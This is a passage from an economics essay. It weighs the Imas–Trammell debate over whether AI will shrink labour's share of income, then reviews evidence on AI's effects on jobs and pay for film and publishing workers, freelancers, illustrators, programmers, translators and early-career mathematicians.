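Technology had the opposite effect. The price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods fell by about 3% a year before 1982 and about 6% a year afterwards, and firms replaced workers with the cheaper equipment. Hubmer's model matches the history since the 1950s. The two forces roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s, and after that the effect of technology was larger. Labour's share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007, most of all for goods whose production relied heavily on equipment. Households with the same real income bought things that contained less human work in the 2010s than in the 1980s, mainly because producers needed less labour to make them.

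Trammell reads this as support for his view. In his interpretation, new products that use more capital keep replacing old ones within each of Hubmer's 362 categories of goods. That is plausible, but Hubmer did not measure new products, and cheaper machines making the same products would produce the same pattern in his data.

The study has other limits as evidence on this question. Labour-intensive goods are not necessarily human-intrinsic. A hotel bill, for example, pays for laundry workers whom guests never meet. The explanation also depends on Hubmer's estimate that capital replaces labour easily, with an elasticity of substitution above one. Most of the studies Jones and Tonetti rely on put that elasticity well below one. When Hubmer made the model match investment data, labour's share in the model fell by 3.7 points instead of 5.3. Imas told Patel that the decline itself is disputed,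 because one researcher found no fall after holding the accounting rules constant over time.

### Imas's replies

Imas thinks singers are the wrong example because new machine-made goods would have to displace demand for the whole relational sector, including teaching and care, not only concerts.

He also points out that the very rich, who can afford anything factories make, spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and food prepared by people. Imas argues that factories put craftsmen out of work because buyers on tight budgets needed a shirt and chose the cheap one. Once everybody can afford plenty of shirts, more people may want one made by a tailor.

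Trammell replied in the comments under the essay that studying today's billionaires to forecast ordinary people's future spending is like studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England to predict the budget of an American on $40,000 a year. The medieval lord probably spent a larger share of his income on musicians and servants than the American does, because he had no car or television to buy. In the comments on Ozimek's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a reader similarly wrote that richer people bought more horses in 1880 and still do, but there are far fewer horses now.

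Imas replied that medieval lords had no cheap machine-made alternatives to human work, while today's rich have plenty and still choose human work. Trammell answered that they do so only because nobody has yet invented the things they would prefer. Trammell seems right on this point, because current spending can show how people choose among the goods that exist, but not how they would choose if there were better ones. Imas later accepted the logic in the interview with Patel, saying that labour's share goes to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grows fast enough and the variety of human ones does not.

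Imas has the stronger argument about singers. Trammell acknowledged that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a lot over time, in which case the Mongolian example is misleading. Comin and colleagues found that services have grown, but nobody could automate most nursing or teaching in those years, so we can't tell from that growth whether patients and parents wanted a person or had no alternative.

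### What would decide between them

Labour's total share of income will not settle the dispute soon, because Imas and Trammell both expect it to fall and many other things affect it. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported in September that the share had reached its low before the AI boom began. Gregory Daco, an economist at EY-Parthenon, told her that the recent productivity gains also predated AI.

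More specific measurements would help, but economists have few of them. Imas told Patel that they do not know how strongly demand for most goods responds to prices, and that the US database of the tasks in each job is of poor quality and seldom updated. He wants a "Manhattan Project for data". These five measurements would bear most directly on the disagreement:

| What to measure | Result that would favour Imas | Result that would favour Trammell |
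|---|---|---|
| What people at different incomes pay to keep a person in a service | The extra payment grows faster than income | It shrinks as the machine's version improves |
| Spending on human services by households with the same real income, decade by decade | Its share of the budget holds steady or rises | Its share falls as new products appear |
| Human work in recently invented products, along the whole supply chain | About as much as in older products | Close to none |
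| Time people spend with human services that are cheap or free | It holds up as AI entertainment and care improve | It falls |
| The price of computing as capacity grows | It falls faster than capacity grows | New uses keep it high |

In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown. In Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law, the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. If that continued, machine owners' product would lose value faster than they could make more of it, which is how labour's share rises in his first formula.

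The pattern may be changing. Patel said in June 2026 that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. More capable models had made the same chip more useful. This is consistent with a rising ceiling, but a chip shortage would also keep rents high, and the shortage could end when manufacturers catch up with demand.

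## Jobs and pay in creative and research work so far

Since the first popular image generators and ChatGPT came out in 2022, American film and publishing companies have cut their total number of employees, and freelance writers, translators and illustrators have been getting less work. The average pay of artists has not clearly fallen. It is hard to tell how much of this AI caused, because many of the figures have no comparison group.

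### Jobs in film, publishing and live entertainment

The economics writer Joseph Politano calculated in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Media employment had fallen this far for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now.

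Politano does not attribute all of this to AI. Hollywood studios have merged and moved production abroad, and audiences have moved to social media. Newspapers and magazines have been losing jobs for decades. Media companies rarely talk about their use of AI, because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights.

Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every kind of digital arts business is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. AI would produce that pattern, but so would viewers giving up television for their phones. Some of the growth in live entertainment is probably a recovery from the pandemic.

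The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the job losses at first. In 2023 AI could not yet make video good enough to replace a film crew, and strikes by writers and actors stopped much of Hollywood's production. Losses have run at around 50,000 a year, though they have sped up somewhat in recent months. If AI is now the main cause, the earlier causes must have faded at about the same rate as AI's effect grew, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

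Politano compares the present with what the internet did to music. In 2000 the band Metallica sued the file-sharing site Napster and won, but piracy kept pushing down the price of songs. A month's access to nearly all recorded music now costs about as much as one album did then. Musicians came to treat recordings partly as advertising for concerts, which now provide more of their income. This is an example of the shift towards in-person work that Imas expects, but it doesn't help people who have no live version of their work to sell, such as film editors and illustrators.

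### The pay of people who still have work

The economist Christos Makridis reached a less alarming conclusion in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. In an earlier version, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with, then checked whether the highly exposed ones did worse than the others after ChatGPT's release.

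| Occupation | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors | about 0.50 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

The data on pay and employment run from 2017 to 2024. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, pay did slightly better in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the difference could easily be chance. In a large Census Bureau survey, which covers freelancers better, exposed artists earned a little more in 2023 but had lost part of that gain by 2024. Employment was more mixed, and some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, calls those differences modest.

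The clearest change was in working hours, which rose from 2022 among artists exposed to AI and stayed higher through 2024. Their hourly pay may have fallen, because someone who works 10% more hours for the same income earns about 9% less per hour. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it is very unlikely to have caused the start of the rise in hours.

Politano and Makridis can both be right, partly because they count different people. Politano's industry job totals include a film studio's accountants and drivers, while Makridis looked at artists in any industry. An editor who loses a studio job and goes freelance usually drops out of the industry's total but can still appear in the Census Bureau's survey as a working artist. Makridis's data also end in 2024, while Politano's continue into the summer of 2026.

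Average pay can also stay steady or rise because lower-paid workers have lost their jobs. Suppose a trade has 60 experienced artists who each earn $70,000 and 40 beginners who each earn $30,000, for an average of $54,000. If 20 beginners lose their work, the average for the remaining 80 rises to $60,000, although nobody has had a raise.

Makridis's method is limited too, because it compares artists with other artists and would miss a loss that hit all of them equally. Its exposure scores also cover language models, not image or music generators. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay by 2024, but it provides little evidence about what has happened since.

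### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms should show the effects of AI early, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting jobs. Researchers mostly compare freelancers whose work AI can do with freelancers whose work it can't, before and after a new tool comes out. Suppose contracts for translators fall from 100 to 80 while contracts for photographers fall from 100 to 90. Because photographers lost contracts too, researchers would attribute only the gap between 80 and 90 to the tool, a loss of about 11%. This method works if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

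Demirci and colleagues found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. Both figures come from the summary in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a paper about Bangladeshi freelancers.

The newest study of this kind is *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang scored each field of work by the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. Translation scored highest, at 0.8, and photography scored 0.02. The table compares the most exposed field with one that had no exposure.

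| Change after ChatGPT, relative to unexposed work | Whole period | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles over those with weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced freelancers over lower-priced ones | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

All three effects have grown with time. Clients in exposed fields are hiring less, and those who do hire care less about a freelancer's training, experience and ratings. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation, meaning that buyers treat workers as interchangeable and choose on price. Earlier experiments suggest that this happens because AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts. An AI assistant made customer-support staff 15% more productive on average, and the least experienced gained most. If a beginner's work with AI comes close to an expert's,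 the client has less reason to pay for the expert.

Siddiq and Zhang also used a statistical model to measure how much each part of a freelancer's profile helps to predict demand, and found that descriptions, credentials and reputation all helped less in exposed fields. I would give this result less weight than the table, because a profile's text also reveals the freelancer's trade. If clients wanted fewer translations, the text of a translator's profile would predict fewer contracts, even if clients valued skill as much as ever.

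The sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. It leaves out beginners who joined after 2022. It also leaves out freelancers who gave up and closed their accounts, so the true losses are probably larger. The exposure scores ignore image and music generators, and count audio and music production as unexposed. If those freelancers also lost work to AI, the comparison understates the losses in exposed fields.

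#### Smaller jobs and bigger projects

More recent counts are less rigorous but show a similar pattern. The Chinese site Huxiu (October 2026) reported that the data company Vollna had analyzed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (down 32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell by 29.3% and all posts by 19.1%. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, such as those for a poster or a few product descriptions.

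These are raw counts, so they also reflect other changes on the platform. The gap between 29.3% and 19.1% is more informative than either figure alone, because it suggests that entry-level posts shrank by about 13% relative to the whole market.

AI has also created freelance work, but much of it doesn't pay better. Huxiu reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) describes rising demand for people to fix bad AI output, and complaints from freelancers that clients offer too little for the work.

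OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, emphasised that AI-related projects have larger budgets. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), the study found that fixed budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other work of the same kind posted in the same month, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The budgets therefore seem to be larger mostly because the projects are bigger. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the idea that AI creates work, and the study does not show that AI caused the differences.

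#### Translators and programmers

The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that translators' earnings on freelance platforms fell while their prices barely changed, so they lost income mainly because they got fewer jobs. Web developers completed more jobs after ChatGPT's release, and their average earnings rose.

Not all programmers have gained. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Teutloff et al., 2025) found that demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields that AI complements, such as machine learning, but fell for beginners in the same fields. In work that AI can replace, demand fell most for short jobs. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) cites Upwork figures showing that freelancers whose work is at least a quarter coding earned 11% more for the same jobs in 2025 than in November 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 8% in that time, so the real gain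 is small unless Upwork had already adjusted for inflation. The figures also predate the AI agents that now finish a day's programming on their own.

### Illustrators

Illustrators mostly work outside the big platforms, so the main evidence on them comes from surveys. Britain's Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 of them in 2026, according to a *Beijing News* report citing the British trade magazine *The Bookseller*. Forty-six per cent said they had lost work because a client used AI, up from 32% in 2025. Of those who could estimate the loss, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the past year, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more.

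AI has also changed the work that illustrators still get. Clients had sent 62% of them AI images as part of a brief and asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one. About three in ten had faced pressure to accept lower fees.

More than half of respondents said their income had fallen, but the association also blamed a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and illustrators cannot always know why a client stopped hiring them.

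German illustrators report a similar mood but better prices. In Illustratoren Organisation's *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025), 63% of 856 illustrators said they felt the effects of AI, compared with 23% in 2023. More than half had raised their hourly rates or planned to, and more had succeeded in raising them than in 2023. But 58% wanted more illustration work, and the most common obstacle was a lack of orders. As with the translators, AI seems to have affected the number of jobs before it affected prices.

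Behaviour online gives some support to what illustrators say. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site where illustrators share their pictures. Those who drew characters that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. Illustrators facing more AI competition also spread their work over more subjects and avoided the tags that AI images tended to use. Uploads are not income, but the study compared illustrators on the same site, so a weak economy would not easily explain the difference. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that AI images also squeezed out human creators on the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, while raising total sales there.

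#### Where beginners used to start

For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I.*, the sociologists Caitlin Petre and Julia Ticona spent a year interviewing authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists, along with union leaders, lawyers and technologists. They concluded that AI threatens people's ability to make a living from creative work more than it threatens creativity.

Petre and Ticona worry most about losing the routine work that pays beginners while they learn. The illustrator Karla Ortiz, who comes from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico, started out colouring comics and making art for video game companies, and told them she could not have become an artist without those jobs. Optimists such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expect AI to replace the median worker but not the best. Petre and Ticona reply that many of the best were median in their twenties and improved through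 years of paid practice. If that practice disappears, people with family money will have an even bigger advantage.

Petre and Ticona also argue that companies may cut jobs even if AI does the work badly. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell observed that organisations copy one another when they don't understand a new technology well. Petre and Ticona think media companies are doing this with AI. Sam Wheeler of the Writers Guild of America East told them that companies fought hard against limits on AI in contract talks but seemed to have no definite plans for using it. Interviews like these cannot show how many jobs have gone, but the fall in entry-level posts on Upwork fits their account.

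### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The differences between translators, programmers and beginners make more sense if you ask which part of a job AI takes over. Autor and Thompson call this the expertise framework and illustrate it with two kinds of clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerise forty years ago.

| | What computers took over | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
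| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and working out prices | −13% | +175% |

Computers automated the easy part of accounting clerks' work and left them with difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose. For inventory clerks, computers automated the hard part and left counting and stocking shelves, which nearly anyone can do. More people could compete for those jobs, so pay fell.

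Autor and Thompson studied how changes in required expertise related to pay and employment in 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured a task's expertise by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large change, its pay rose by 18%. When required expertise fell, pay fell too. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction to pay.

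Programming has so far looked more like accounting. AI writes the routine code, and people who can decide what to build and spot mistakes have become more valuable, while beginners have less to offer. Translation looks more like inventory work, since AI now translates the text and often leaves a person to correct it. The same is true of illustrators paid to redraw AI pictures.

But employment of inventory clerks nearly tripled, whereas freelancers in translation and other fields exposed to AI have lost contracts. Autor and Thompson's framework allows for this because it treats the amount of work as a separate factor. If AI takes over so many tasks that clients need fewer people, both jobs and pay can fall, even if the remaining work is easy.

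The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skill for an editorial assistant. Colouring a comic is a chore for an established illustrator, but the young Karla Ortiz made her living from it. An AI that colours comics could therefore raise the illustrator's pay and end the career of someone who makes a living from colouring.

The part of a job that gets automated can also change over time. Autor and Thompson expect Amazon's warehouse jobs, which software first made simpler, to become more technical, better paid and scarcer as robots take over the lifting. The reverse could happen to programmers. If AI learns to decide what to build as well as it writes code, deciding what to build will lose the premium it now earns, much as wages rise and then collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Autor and Thompson's data end in 2018, so they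 cannot show how fast that might happen.

### Young mathematicians

Most scientists have salaried jobs, so freelance platforms are a poor guide to their work. The best recent evidence on research careers is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, an October 2026 survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely to stay.

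| Question | More negative answer | More positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a tenured job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% feel less motivated | 10% feel more motivated |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on October 6 and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may well be worse now. But people who were upset about AI had more reason to take part, and the survey took place during a few months of shocking news, which is a bad time to ask people about a forty-year career. Academic jobs in mathematics were also scarce long before AI could prove theorems.

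Romero thinks the answers could become self-fulfilling. If enough students leave, there will be fewer people to teach the next generation, whether or not universities would have hired the students who left.

In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI has taken over the hardest part of a mathematician's job. Under their framework, pay should then fall unless the interpreting work that Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to do needs as much expertise as finding proofs did. The survey cannot settle this because it measured expectations rather than jobs. Universities make many of their offers for the next academic year in winter and spring, so the first hiring round since AI's big results will not end until 2027.
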